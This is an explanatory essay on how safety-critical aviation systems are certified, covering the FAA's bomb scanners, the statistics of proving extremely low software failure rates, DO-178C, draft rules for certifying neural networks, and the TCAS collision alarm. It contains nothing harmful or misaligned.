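The FAA awarded a production contract in 1988 and bought six scanners to try at airports. In November it announced that it would propose requiring airlines to use them on international flights. Five weeks later a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. In April 1989 the Secretary of Transportation, Samuel Skinner, presented the scanners as the government's response to the bombing. According to *Explosive Detection Producing Explosive Controversy* (McGuire, 1989), the schedule was almost exactly the one announced before the bombing.

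In June 1989 Congress passed a law directing the FAA to require detection equipment "equivalent to or better than" thermal neutron analysis, which made one company's product the industry standard. The FAA issued its rule in September, and the first machine began operating at Kennedy Airport in New York that month.

By then the scanner's performance figures were already in dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA's New Bomb Detector Flawed, Researchers Say* reported that it could find about 95% of bombs with a false alarm rate of 4 to 5%, which meant opening about 30 bags on a typical jumbo jet flight. But those figures applied to bombs containing about 2.5 pounds of explosive. The FAA had chosen that quantity earlier in the decade, when safety experts assumed that only a fairly big bomb could bring down an airliner. Published estimates of the Pan Am bomb's size ranged from less than one pound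 to two pounds. The scanner could be set to look for smaller quantities, but lowering a detection threshold usually produces more false alarms, and the scanner's developer, Tsahi Gozani, conceded that they would rise "dramatically".

Gozani argued that an imperfect system was far better than none, and that this one could improve. Edith Holleman, who was investigating the scanner for a member of Congress, thought it "crazy" to spend half a billion dollars or more on machines that would not have saved the Pan Am victims. Gozani's argument is partly reasonable, since a scanner that finds only larger bombs still forces an attacker to do without them. But it is weaker because the FAA was planning to commit the airlines to so many machines for a decade.

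The airlines had practical objections too. Each machine cost a million dollars and weighed about ten tons, and the one at Kennedy needed its own building. Security staff at the airline TWA described a rush hour at Kennedy with 20 wide-body departures, each carrying 200 passengers with two bags apiece, or 8,000 bags in all. At six seconds a bag, which McGuire calls optimistic, a single scanner would take more than 13 hours to screen them. Forecasts of the total cost ranged from $175 million for 150 machines, in Time's *False Alarms or No Alarms?*, to the airlines' own figure of up to $4.5 billion over ten years. The FAA judged the scanners worth the money, but Arthur Kosatka, who chaired the security committee of an association of airport operators, called its analysis "all guesswork".

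In a May 1990 report, a presidential commission on aviation security objected to the deployment. It found that the scanner could not detect the amount of explosive thought to have destroyed the Pan Am aircraft without producing an unacceptably high rate of false alarms. It also criticised the scanner's specification. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (1994), the FAA's own staff had estimated how much explosive the scanner needed to detect. Nobody had used a computer to model a bomb's effect or set off explosives inside a pressurised hull to find out how much it takes to destroy an airliner.

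The scanner had passed verification but failed validation. Lee Grodzins, a physicist who advised the FAA, said much the same in 1989, calling it a "very fine system" that had met its criteria. The neural network did not cause this failure. A better one might have produced fewer false alarms at smaller quantities of explosive, but training could not establish how much explosive the scanner needed to detect. That required blowing up aircraft, and by 1994 an Air Force laboratory was doing so for the FAA with retired military planes.

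Under the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990, the FAA could no longer make airlines buy explosives detectors until its administrator had certified the equipment, using tests designed with outside scientists. The tests had to show that it could detect, "under realistic air carrier operating conditions", the kinds and amounts of explosive likely to cause catastrophic damage to an airliner. The Act also set a goal of having new equipment in place by November 1993, which the FAA missed. The agency continued testing the neutron scanner, and officials maintained in 1994 that it was "still as good" as any other automated device at high speed, but the plan to install it everywhere did not go ahead.

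### What a certificate required

The FAA published draft criteria in *Explosive Detection Systems; Proposed Criteria for Certification* (1992) and adopted its standard in September 1993. A machine had to reach the required figure on three measures at once, and the FAA made only one of those figures public.

| Measure | Requirement | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | A minimum for each category of explosive | Classified |
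| False alarm rate | A maximum | Classified |
| Throughput | A minimum number of bags per hour | 450 |

The third measure was needed because a scanner that spent five minutes on every suitcase could score well on the other two and still be too slow for an airport. All the figures applied only to the automatic part of the system, and detection up to the first alarm could not depend on human "skill, vigilance, or judgement". The FAA certified only complete systems. A manufacturer first submitted its own test results, then shipped the machine to the FAA's Technical Center in Atlantic City and paid for the tests there.

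The published criteria did not cover how a machine's decision rule was produced, so a neural network and a set of hand-written conditions would have faced the same test. This suits a trained system, whose rule reviewers cannot read anyway. But it makes the assessment depend entirely on the bags in the test, with no other evidence to use if those bags differ from what passengers carry.

In 1990, the aviation security committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, recommended testing explosives detectors in three phases. Testers would first use pure explosives to find the smallest amount a machine could detect, then add materials likely to interfere with detection, and finally test a variety of bags at an airport, some with explosives and some without. In a second report, *Detection of Explosives for Commercial Aviation Security* (1993),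 the council supplied a general test protocol and asked the FAA to keep monitoring machines after installation. It wanted every scanner at an airport to perform at least as well as the one that had passed the test, which a laboratory test of a single machine could not guarantee.

The FAA planned to certify scanners without airport tests of its own. Officials told GAO that the laboratory test would take about a week and that airport tests would add six months. They also pointed out that airports did not want live explosives, and that no airport was typical. Officials elsewhere in the Department of Transportation had a solution to the worst of these problems, which was to use real explosives in the laboratory and harmless imitations at the airport.

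The FAA asked manufacturers to test their machines at airports, but only on passengers' ordinary luggage, so the tests would measure false alarms and not detection. Manufacturers didn't have to use a machine representative of the production model, and no FAA staff would observe. GAO staff were present when the FAA took four machines to Miami's airport to study the characteristics of baggage. In the heat, damp and dirt beneath the terminal, two of the four were out of action for two days. The certification standard had no reliability requirement. Officials said the technology was too new to have a performance history on which to base one.

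GAO also found that the FAA's technical staff did not evaluate the software that flagged bags as suspicious. They relied on the manufacturers' progress reports and said they lacked the expertise to do more. Reading a neural network's code would not have shown them much about which bags would set it off, but they could still have asked where the training bags came from and whether the test bags were different.

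GAO recommended that the FAA test every candidate machine at airports before certifying it. The FAA replied that it would test machines at airports "as necessary", after approving them but before ordering their widespread use. GAO noted that the FAA had never before committed to any such tests and had not said how it would decide when they were necessary.

### Half a million false alarms per bomb

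Bombs may be much rarer than one bag in a million. If one bag in ten million contains a bomb, a false alarm rate of 5% gives about 500,000 false alarms for each bomb. (Both rates are invented, although the second is close to what the neutron scanner managed.)

A scanner that handles 450 bags an hour, 16 hours a day, takes nearly four years to screen ten million bags. In that time it screens one bomb and gives 500,000 false alarms, about one every two minutes and forty seconds of operation. Raising the probability of detection from 95% to 100% does not reduce the false alarms, and halving the false alarm rate still leaves 250,000. A screener who waved through every flagged bag without opening it would make only one mistake in half a million decisions, but that mistake would let the bomb through. Airline experts quoted by GAO put the chance of finding a bomb in a given bag at one in a billion,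 which would mean 50 million false alarms for each bomb.

Sending flagged bags to a second, slower machine of a different kind can reduce the number of false alarms. If the second machine also flags 5% of harmless bags, and its errors are independent of the first machine's, the 500,000 false alarms fall to 25,000. The pair would miss a few more bombs, since two machines that each detect 95% will together detect about 90%. The errors may well be related, though, and if the things that set off the first machine tend to set off the second, far more than 25,000 false alarms will remain. The National Research Council's committee had concluded in 1990 that no single technology would be good enough, and recommended combining devices that measure different properties. The FAA left most of that work to the airlines, which doubted that they could afford the research.

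Another approach is to make bombs appear more often on the screener's display. By 1994 one manufacturer had a system that inserted the image of an explosive device into the picture of an ordinary bag, then displayed a message that it was a test before anyone could act on it. This let screeners practise on a target they might otherwise never see.

The rarity of explosives also limits what an airport can learn from experience. Every harmless bag tests the false alarm rate, so staff will have a good estimate of it within days. They can measure the probability of detection only on bags that contain explosives, and on these figures one machine would scan one such bag every four years. Unless testers plant imitation bombs, a scanner that has stopped detecting anything looks like one that is working well, and may even look better because it has probably stopped sounding false alarms too.

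### Certified machines at real airports

By early 1999 the FAA had certified three systems, all of them X-ray machines from one company, InVision, and none a neutron scanner. They used computed tomography, which builds up an image in slices, as hospital scanners do. It is unclear from the published evaluations whether training played any part in the machines' decision rules. The evaluations are still the best evidence of how far certification could be relied on, because they show how certified machines performed in use.

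The FAA began testing the InVision CTX-5000 SP at airports in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila in 1995. *Bulk Explosives Detection*, a later review by a National Research Council panel, compares the San Francisco results with those from the laboratory. Automatic detection fell only slightly, from 106% of the required rate in the laboratory to 102% at the airport.

*Aviation Security* (Stefani, 1998), testimony to Congress from the Department of Transportation's inspector general's office, put the machine's false alarm rate at up to 169% above the certification standard. The panel reported rates 113 to 150% above the standard in the San Francisco trial and 125 to 250% above it in early 1998. The panel's figures may be overstated, since it also refers to a "50 percent increase", which suggests that it sometimes wrote "150 percent higher" when it meant 150% of the standard. If the secret limit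 were 10 harmless bags in 100, a rate 169% above the limit would be about 27 bags and a rate 169% of the limit would be about 17, both too high for the certification test that the machine had passed.

Stefani and the panel both pointed to the laboratory's test bags, which lacked many of the things that set off false alarms at airports, such as food. The panel recommended packing test bags with what people really carry, including books, toiletries, jewellery, liquids and sand.

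The laboratory's measure of throughput was also misleading, because it assumed a continuous flow of bags and left out the time an operator needs to decide whether an alarm is real. In the first San Francisco test, this took 50 seconds on average. At that pace, a machine screening 450 bags an hour with a false alarm rate of 20% (an invented figure) would produce 90 false alarms and 75 minutes of work for an operator every hour. Airlines rarely used the machines that heavily. Ten of the eleven that Stefani's office reviewed were screening fewer than 200 bags a day, less than an hour's work at the 225 bags an hour that Stefani gives as this model's certified speed. That speed is half the published minimum, and the testimony doesn't explain the difference. Stefani worried that operators with so little to do would lose their skill.

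Operators mattered more than was allowed for in certification. In the airport trials, the overall probability of detection fell measurably once people began judging the alarms, because an operator could clear a bag that the machine had correctly flagged. The scoring in the laboratory may have hidden part of this problem. If a bag contained an explosive and the alarm went off, testers counted a detection, even if the machine had reacted to something harmless elsewhere in the bag. At an airport, an operator who checked the flagged object would find something harmless, such as a jar of jam, and clear the bag with the explosive still inside. The Bach perceptron had also given a correct answer for the wrong reason, and testers cannot catch this mistake if they score only the answer. The panel advised the FAA to record whether each alarm pointed to the explosive itself.

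Correcting any of this required data from airports, and the panel found that the FAA had no plan for collecting them. On visits to three airports, the panel saw no sign that anyone was measuring the installed machines' performance, although InVision had started gathering figures on its own. In 1998 the FAA acknowledged the gap between laboratory and airport but had no plans to change its certification process. The panel recommended that the FAA look into making airport tests part of certification, which GAO had asked for in 1994.

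## Can testing show that a failure is a one-in-a-billion event?

A system failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No test can run long enough to check that, so aviation authorities approve software mainly by examining how people specified, wrote and tested it. A trained neural network doesn't fit this approach, and the standards meant to deal with the problem are still drafts as of December 2026.

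### Where the billion comes from

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the accident record. According to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those. New designs were to do no worse, so regulators allowed one catastrophe per ten million flight hours from all system failures combined. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible system failures that could destroy it, and split the allowance equally among them, which limits each to one in a billion per flight hour.

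The figure of a hundred was a convenient assumption, but the resulting target is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, according to a calculation cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Since an aircraft has many such systems, a target ten times looser would make crashes likely.

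Engineers can get near this figure for hardware by testing parts and multiplying the probabilities that they fail. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours, and a second pump fails independently of it, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in ten billion. This doesn't work for software. A program fails when an input triggers a fault that was there from the first day, not because it wears out. A second copy doesn't help, because it has the same faults and will fail on the same input.

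### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). A system with a fairly high λ could still get through n hours by luck, so statisticians find the λ at which a failure-free run would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n failures per hour.

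| Hours without a failure | Time on one unit | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 3 in a thousand hours |
| 1 million | 114 years | 3 in a million hours |
| 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1 in a billion hours |

Testing 1,000 units side by side would cut the last entry to 342 years. A single failure would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the engineers corrected the fault, they would have a new program, and strictly speaking the count would start again. All of this assumes that the test conditions match real flying, which had proved hard to arrange in simulated bomber raids.

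NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated similar figures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a slightly stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single unit that met this target would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 units on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

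Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could take a shortcut by plotting how a program improves as programmers remove bugs, which it usually does, and extending the curve. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. They fitted a curve to these results and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would almost never fail. The shortcut also works only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

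Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test records of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, testers had run the program for 22 times as long as they could expect it to run before its next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Testing finds the common bugs first, so the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

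Their own argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which an engineer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the engineer starts out knowing nothing, then after any period without a failure, there is a 50:50 chance that the system will run for as long again without one. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give a 50:50 chance of another thousand. To conclude from the same test that the system has a 50:50 chance of running for a million hours, the engineer must have more or less believed this beforehand, and the test will have added very little to that belief.

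Testing can much more easily show that a system is reliable enough if the system rarely has to act. A computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor has to respond to perhaps one emergency a year, and testers can simulate thousands of emergencies in a few weeks. At the Sizewell B reactor in England, the software-based protection system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 emergencies, a modest target because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. *Letter to the Editor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the target with high confidence. This method doesn't work for a flight-control computer, because it has to respond correctly to ten or more inputs every second.

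### Three programs and a vote

Another idea was to use redundancy, which works for pumps. Three teams write separate programs from the same specification, and the aircraft follows the majority. Suppose each program fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two or more programs will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Testers could check each program individually in a few weeks.

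The estimated failure rate depends on whether different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculated that without assuming independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred hours. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

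One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give another, which applies even if the teams never influence each other: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and each program fails on a tenth of the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, because all their failures fall in the same small group of hard inputs. The second program is still useful, but both programs fail together a tenth as often as one fails alone, rather than a thousandth as often, as independence would imply.

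Testing also can't show that a particular set of programs is independent enough. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably record no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that the versions were independent. Using separate versions is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that a failure is a one-in-a-billion event.

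### Checking the work

The aviation industry had already stopped trying to put such a number on software failure. Its main software standard is DO-178, published by RTCA, a US body in which manufacturers and authorities agree on technical standards. The 1985 edition said that its committee had looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors and found that "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) notes that the current edition, DO-178C (2011), takes the same position, and defends it.

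Littlewood and Strigini thought this inconsistent. If the one-in-a-billion target comes from an analysis of what passengers can tolerate, it should cover every cause of a crash, including software design faults. Regulators were in effect admitting that they couldn't prove the target had been met and accepting weaker evidence instead. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

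*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes how a new aircraft is approved. The authority first settles which regulations and special conditions apply, and the manufacturer then proposes how it will comply. For software, this normally means following DO-178C. The work starts with hazard classification, in which engineers consider what would happen if a function stopped, went wrong or did something unintended. The worst outcome determines how much checking the software gets.

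| Worst effect of a failure | Airborne level | Objectives to meet | Code that tests must exercise | Nearest ground level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every condition within every decision | AL1 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision | AL2 |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement | AL3 |
| Minor | D | 26 | No minimum | AL5 |
| None | E | 0 | No minimum | AL6 |

The ground levels are defined in DO-278A, a companion standard for air traffic control, navigation and surveillance systems. It has an extra level, AL4, between the equivalents of C and D. Ground systems can have extreme targets too. In one FAA air traffic control project, a key computer system was allowed about three seconds of downtime a year. But control centres use a lot of commercial software, such as operating systems, whose makers never produced the paperwork that an aircraft manufacturer would.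 DO-278A therefore includes guidance on commercial products, and service experience can make up for some of the missing paperwork.

Most of the objectives concern requirements, the written statements of what the software must do. On the A320, for example, panels called spoilers rise from the wings after landing to press the aircraft onto the runway. They must never do this in the air, so under a simplified version of the rule, the software raises them only if the left and right landing gear are both carrying weight, or if the wheels are spinning fast. Engineers break this requirement down into more detailed ones, programmers write code for each, and testers write tests for each. Every link must be traceable in both directions, so that an auditor can pick any requirement and find the code that implements it, or pick any line of code and find out why it is there. If a line has no requirement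 behind it, the developers must remove or justify it.

Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes "or" where the rule says "left *and* right". At Level C, a single landing with weight on both sides can run every statement in this code, and the spoilers rise as they should. Level B also requires a case in which the spoilers stay down, such as when the aircraft is in flight, and the faulty code passes that too. At Level A, tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes four cases here, including one with weight on the right side only and the wheels not spinning. In that case the spoilers should stay down, but the faulty code raises them, so the tester finds the mistake.

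In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed in Warsaw in that condition. It touched down on its right wheels first, and the runway was so wet that they didn't spin up. The software kept the spoilers down for several seconds, as specified, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Two people died. A Level A test of this case would have passed, because the tester would have taken the expected result from the same requirement. The software met its requirement, so verification had worked, but validation had failed to catch that the requirement was wrong.

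In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, a short paper on the previous edition of the standard, Daniels (2014), an engineer who supports the standard, uses the Warsaw accident to illustrate how most software-related incidents happen. The program did what its requirements said, but the requirements were wrong for some circumstance that nobody had foreseen. Very few incidents came from software that failed to meet its requirements. This suggests that the checks are good at making software meet its requirements, and shows that mistakes in the requirements themselves can get past them.

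### Stable designs or good standards?

Daniels also reported that more than 22,000 certified jet airliners were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of one in passenger service to a software failure. He found this "comforting and surprising", because there were no public data on why the standard worked or whether its levels made any difference. One analysis of military transport software had found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code.

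In *A small taste of what we're up against*, a 2018 discussion among safety engineers, one participant listed near misses, including an Airbus A330 that pitched down suddenly over the Indian Ocean in October 2008, and argued that software had played a part in some fatal accidents. The count depends largely on whether a "software failure" includes a program that follows a bad requirement. If it does, the Warsaw accident counts, as do the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The industry's software safety record is still extraordinary, given that it can't measure the failure rate it is aiming for.

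John Downer, who studies how societies come to trust technologies, argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that the official explanation of this record is wrong. In that explanation, regulators test parts, combine the results in a model and calculate the reliability of the whole. Downer says these calculations cannot support a claim of one in a billion, because tests never match reality closely enough. For example, engineers test whether an engine can survive bird strikes by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, but they still argue about how many birds to use, what kind and how fast to fire them. Such small doubts hardly matter if an engine has to last 10,000 hours, but any of them could be decisive if it has to last a billion.

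Downer thinks reliability really comes from three things. Manufacturers change their designs very little from one airliner to the next, the aircraft fly for so many hours that rare problems show up, and investigators study every accident and near miss until they understand it. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s because of metal fatigue at the corners of their windows, which pressure tests had missed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Because designs stay similar, a lesson from one aircraft remains useful for the next. Regulators who approve a new airliner rely mostly on the record of the old ones, a process Downer calls "actuarial more than it is predictive". Even fly-by-wire controls, which airlines wanted because they saved weight, had decades of military use before they reached airliners.

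Downer's counterexample is Concorde, which was new in almost every respect. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, which Downer says made it at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. This record fits Downer's theory, but one crash is very little evidence for it. By the usual statistics, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 9,000 flights and one in two million, and the safer end of that range is comparable with other jets.

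Downer also overstates what service experience can prove when he says that it has confirmed the regulators' figures. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million hours a year. By the 3/n rule, the fleet would have to fly for ten years without a system-caused catastrophe to confirm the whole-aircraft target of one in ten million hours, and for a thousand years to confirm the single-system target of one in a billion. Successful types have more or less confirmed the first figure, but no airliner has flown enough to confirm the second.

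Daniels and Tudor defend the standard, arguing that nearly 30 years of service show that meeting the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C is enough, and that the standard provides evidence of safety before an aircraft enters service. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is an incomplete statistical argument, because its supporters would also have to show that most of the systems reached the target and that the standard was the reason. Even then, past success would support only modest confidence. If a method has worked on all of 20 earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will fail on the next one is 1 in 22, far higher than one in a billion.

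The two explanations are hard to separate because the same companies have followed the standard and kept their designs stable. There are other possible explanations too. In *A small taste of what we're up against*, Thomas (2018) points out that a crash can ruin a manufacturer, that investigators examine every crash in detail, and that aircraft are built to survive the failure of individual systems. Rushby thinks the standard is partly responsible but suspects that safety culture and experience also matter, and worries that outsourcing may erode them. Daniels proposed an experiment in which teams would verify an existing program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to different levels and count the defects found at each level. This would at least show whether meeting the extra objectives at Level A uncovers any more defects.

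The incident record suggests that credit belongs partly to the standard and partly to experience in service. Software seldom departs from its requirements, and the standard's tracing and testing are meant to prevent such departures. Wrong requirements are the larger danger, and the industry has mostly found them as Downer describes, by flying the aircraft and investigating what went wrong. Regulators can enforce tracing and testing with a checklist, but learning from service depends more on judgement. As Downer observes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, this is because no rule can perfectly define when a change to a proven design is small enough to be a "light modification".

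### Weights without requirements

Aircraft makers want neural networks for jobs that conventional engineering can't readily do. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. A network might, for example, find the runway in pictures from a camera on the nose.

Hazard classification works as before. If a pilot or autopilot relies on the network in fog and a wrong answer could cause a crash, the failure is classed as catastrophic and the function falls under Level A. The requirements are harder to write. An engineer can write "find the runway" but can't break this down into detailed statements about pixels, which is why a network is needed. Labelled pictures take the place of those statements, but they show what a runway looks like only in the weather, light and places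 where somebody took a picture.

Traceability also fails. Under DO-178C, a line of code with no requirement behind it is a warning sign, but training might set a million weights, and nobody can name the requirement that any one of them implements. An auditor who asked why a particular weight is 0.37 could learn only that this value reduced the errors on the training pictures.

Structural coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network but useless, because it measures which program statements have run, not the weights that determine the network's behaviour. The program is a short loop that multiplies and adds, so a single picture may run every statement in it. Testers could instead record which units switch on, but a network with 1,000 units that are each on or off has more possible combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

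What remains is testing on new pictures, and the 3/n rule applies to those too. If the network gets 10,000 pictures right, its error rate could still be 3 in 10,000. A camera taking ten pictures a second gets through that many in 17 minutes. (Neighbouring pictures are nearly identical, so the errors would come in clusters, which is worse for an aircraft on its final approach than the same number scattered over a year.)

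Networks also undermine the habits that Downer describes. When engineers correct a hand-written rule, they can often show which functions the change affects. But retraining a network on a few hundred extra pictures may alter all its weights slightly, so that it handles the new cases better and some old ones worse. The hours flown with the old version are then weaker evidence about the new one.

Once the weights are fixed after training, engineers can still use the old method to verify that the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly and on time. A fixed network can also be built to give the same output for the same picture every time. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European committee drafting a standard for machine learning, is therefore misleading about such networks when it refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI. However, nobody can predict a network's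 output for a picture that no one has tried.

### Rules still in draft

Three efforts to fill the gap are under way, and none of them had produced a finished standard by early December 2026.

| Document | From | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | EASA | Published November 2025, still a proposal in September 2026 |
| AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | EASA | Draft guidance, published June 2026 |
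| ED-324/ARP6983 | EUROCAE and SAE International | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance, Version I | FAA | Published 2024, sets out principles and plans |

EASA has gone furthest. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) accepts that a trained system's behaviour is hard to describe by breaking down requirements and "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". It therefore wants the data and training examined as closely as code is examined under DO-178C. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate, explain how they chose and labelled the training examples, and show that the examples represent those conditions. They must then test whether the model copes with new cases and small disturbances to its input, and monitor it in service for signs that conditions have drifted from the training data.

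The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA sorts AI into four levels. At Level 0 it only processes information, at Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it takes decisions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention. A tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently checks its output. Similarly, at Sizewell B, the software could be given a target that testers could show it met, because there was a second system. This approach works only if the check is real, and EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

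The concept paper published in June extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA gave the public ten weeks to comment. The proposed amendment would turn the general principles into detailed specifications. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September paper doesn't list that second proposal among its recent publications. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has objected to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track. Taken literally, this objection would rule out most neural networks.

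EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing the joint standard, which is numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. They formed their committee in 2019. It began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a review of where existing standards don't fit machine learning, and released a draft of the standard for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. They have since moved the planned date to 31 December 2026, with a committee meeting scheduled for 7 December. Supporting material, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, is due in mid-2027.

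The FAA has published a plan but no detailed requirements. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed before use, from "learning" ones, which keep changing in service, and proposes to start with low-risk uses and build up experience. This is close to Downer's account of how airliners became safe. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, the agency acknowledged that aviation had no method for assuring the safety of AI. Weitering's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) reports that EASA's roadmap foresees fully autonomous airliners around 2050, but the FAA's gives no dates. There appears to be no second version of the FAA's roadmap yet.

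In the meantime, the FAA deals with each case separately. Urban Air Mobility News reported in 2024 that the agency planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a route to certification early in development. The agency also said it would take a direct part in such projects because they were new or unusual. Without a finished standard, a manufacturer with a trained network has to agree with the FAA on what would count as enough evidence.

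## How was the airliner collision alarm approved and corrected?

TCAS had a finished standard, which engineers, airlines and regulators worked on through most of the 1980s. The system did well in simulations and airline trials before regular service began in 1990. Its most serious fault appeared when a pilot did the opposite of its instruction. Researchers found the fault in early 2000, and a corrected standard followed in 2008.

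### From a radio reply to an instruction

Serious work on collision alarms began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. According to the FAA, the devices that manufacturers built in the late 1960s worked in staged encounters, but the agency and the airlines concluded that they would go off far too often in the crowded air around big airports. They also gave no protection against aircraft without the same equipment. TCAS largely avoids this limitation by using transponders, the radio sets that most aircraft already carried to answer air traffic control radar. Congress ordered airlines to install TCAS after two more collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986.

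As Kuchar and Drumm explain in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), TCAS sends out a signal once a second, and transponders on nearby aircraft reply. TCAS calculates the distance to each aircraft from the time its reply takes, and the reply usually includes the aircraft's altitude. The antenna measures direction too roughly to guide a turn, so all TCAS instructions concern climbing and descending.

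The computer extends both flight paths in straight lines at their present speeds. It divides the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed to get tau, the time left until they are closest. If their heights are also converging, a voice in the cockpit calls "traffic, traffic" between 20 and 48 seconds before the predicted collision, depending on altitude. This traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. Between 15 and 35 seconds before the predicted collision, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot how to manoeuvre, such as "climb, climb". Tau is misleading when aircraft drift together slowly. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 36 knots have 50 seconds left, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner, so the alarm also triggers when aircraft come within a set distance of each other.

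Suppose an airliner is descending through 15,000 feet at 1,800 feet a minute, or 30 feet a second. Another aircraft is flying level at 14,100 feet, six nautical miles ahead, and the two are closing at 720 knots, or a fifth of a nautical mile a second. Tau is therefore 30 seconds, and in that time the airliner will descend 900 feet, to the other aircraft's altitude. If the threshold at this altitude is 30 seconds, the resolution advisory is due now.

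TCAS first chooses between up and down. It calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would take the airliner, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. A climb would leave the airliner nearly 1,200 feet above the other aircraft. The airliner is already descending faster than the standard rate, and continuing that descent would lead to a collision, so TCAS chooses up. It then selects the weakest instruction in that direction that leaves enough room, say 400 feet.

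| Instruction | Vertical separation when closest |
|---|---|
| None (descend at 1,800 feet a minute) | 0 feet |
| Slow the descent to 1,000 feet a minute | 320 feet |
| Slow the descent to 500 feet a minute | 510 feet |
| Level off | 690 feet |
| Climb at 1,500 feet a minute | 1,190 feet |

The pilot therefore gets an instruction to slow the descent to 500 feet a minute. A climb would give more room in this encounter but take the airliner further from where its controller expects it, perhaps towards a third aircraft.

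If both aircraft have TCAS, they must not choose the same direction. Every modern transponder has a unique numerical address, and the aircraft with the lower address has priority. Here that aircraft would send the other a "do not climb" message, and the other's TCAS would choose among the downward instructions. Both computers recalculate every second and can strengthen an instruction or, under certain conditions, reverse it.

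### Every encounter flown twice

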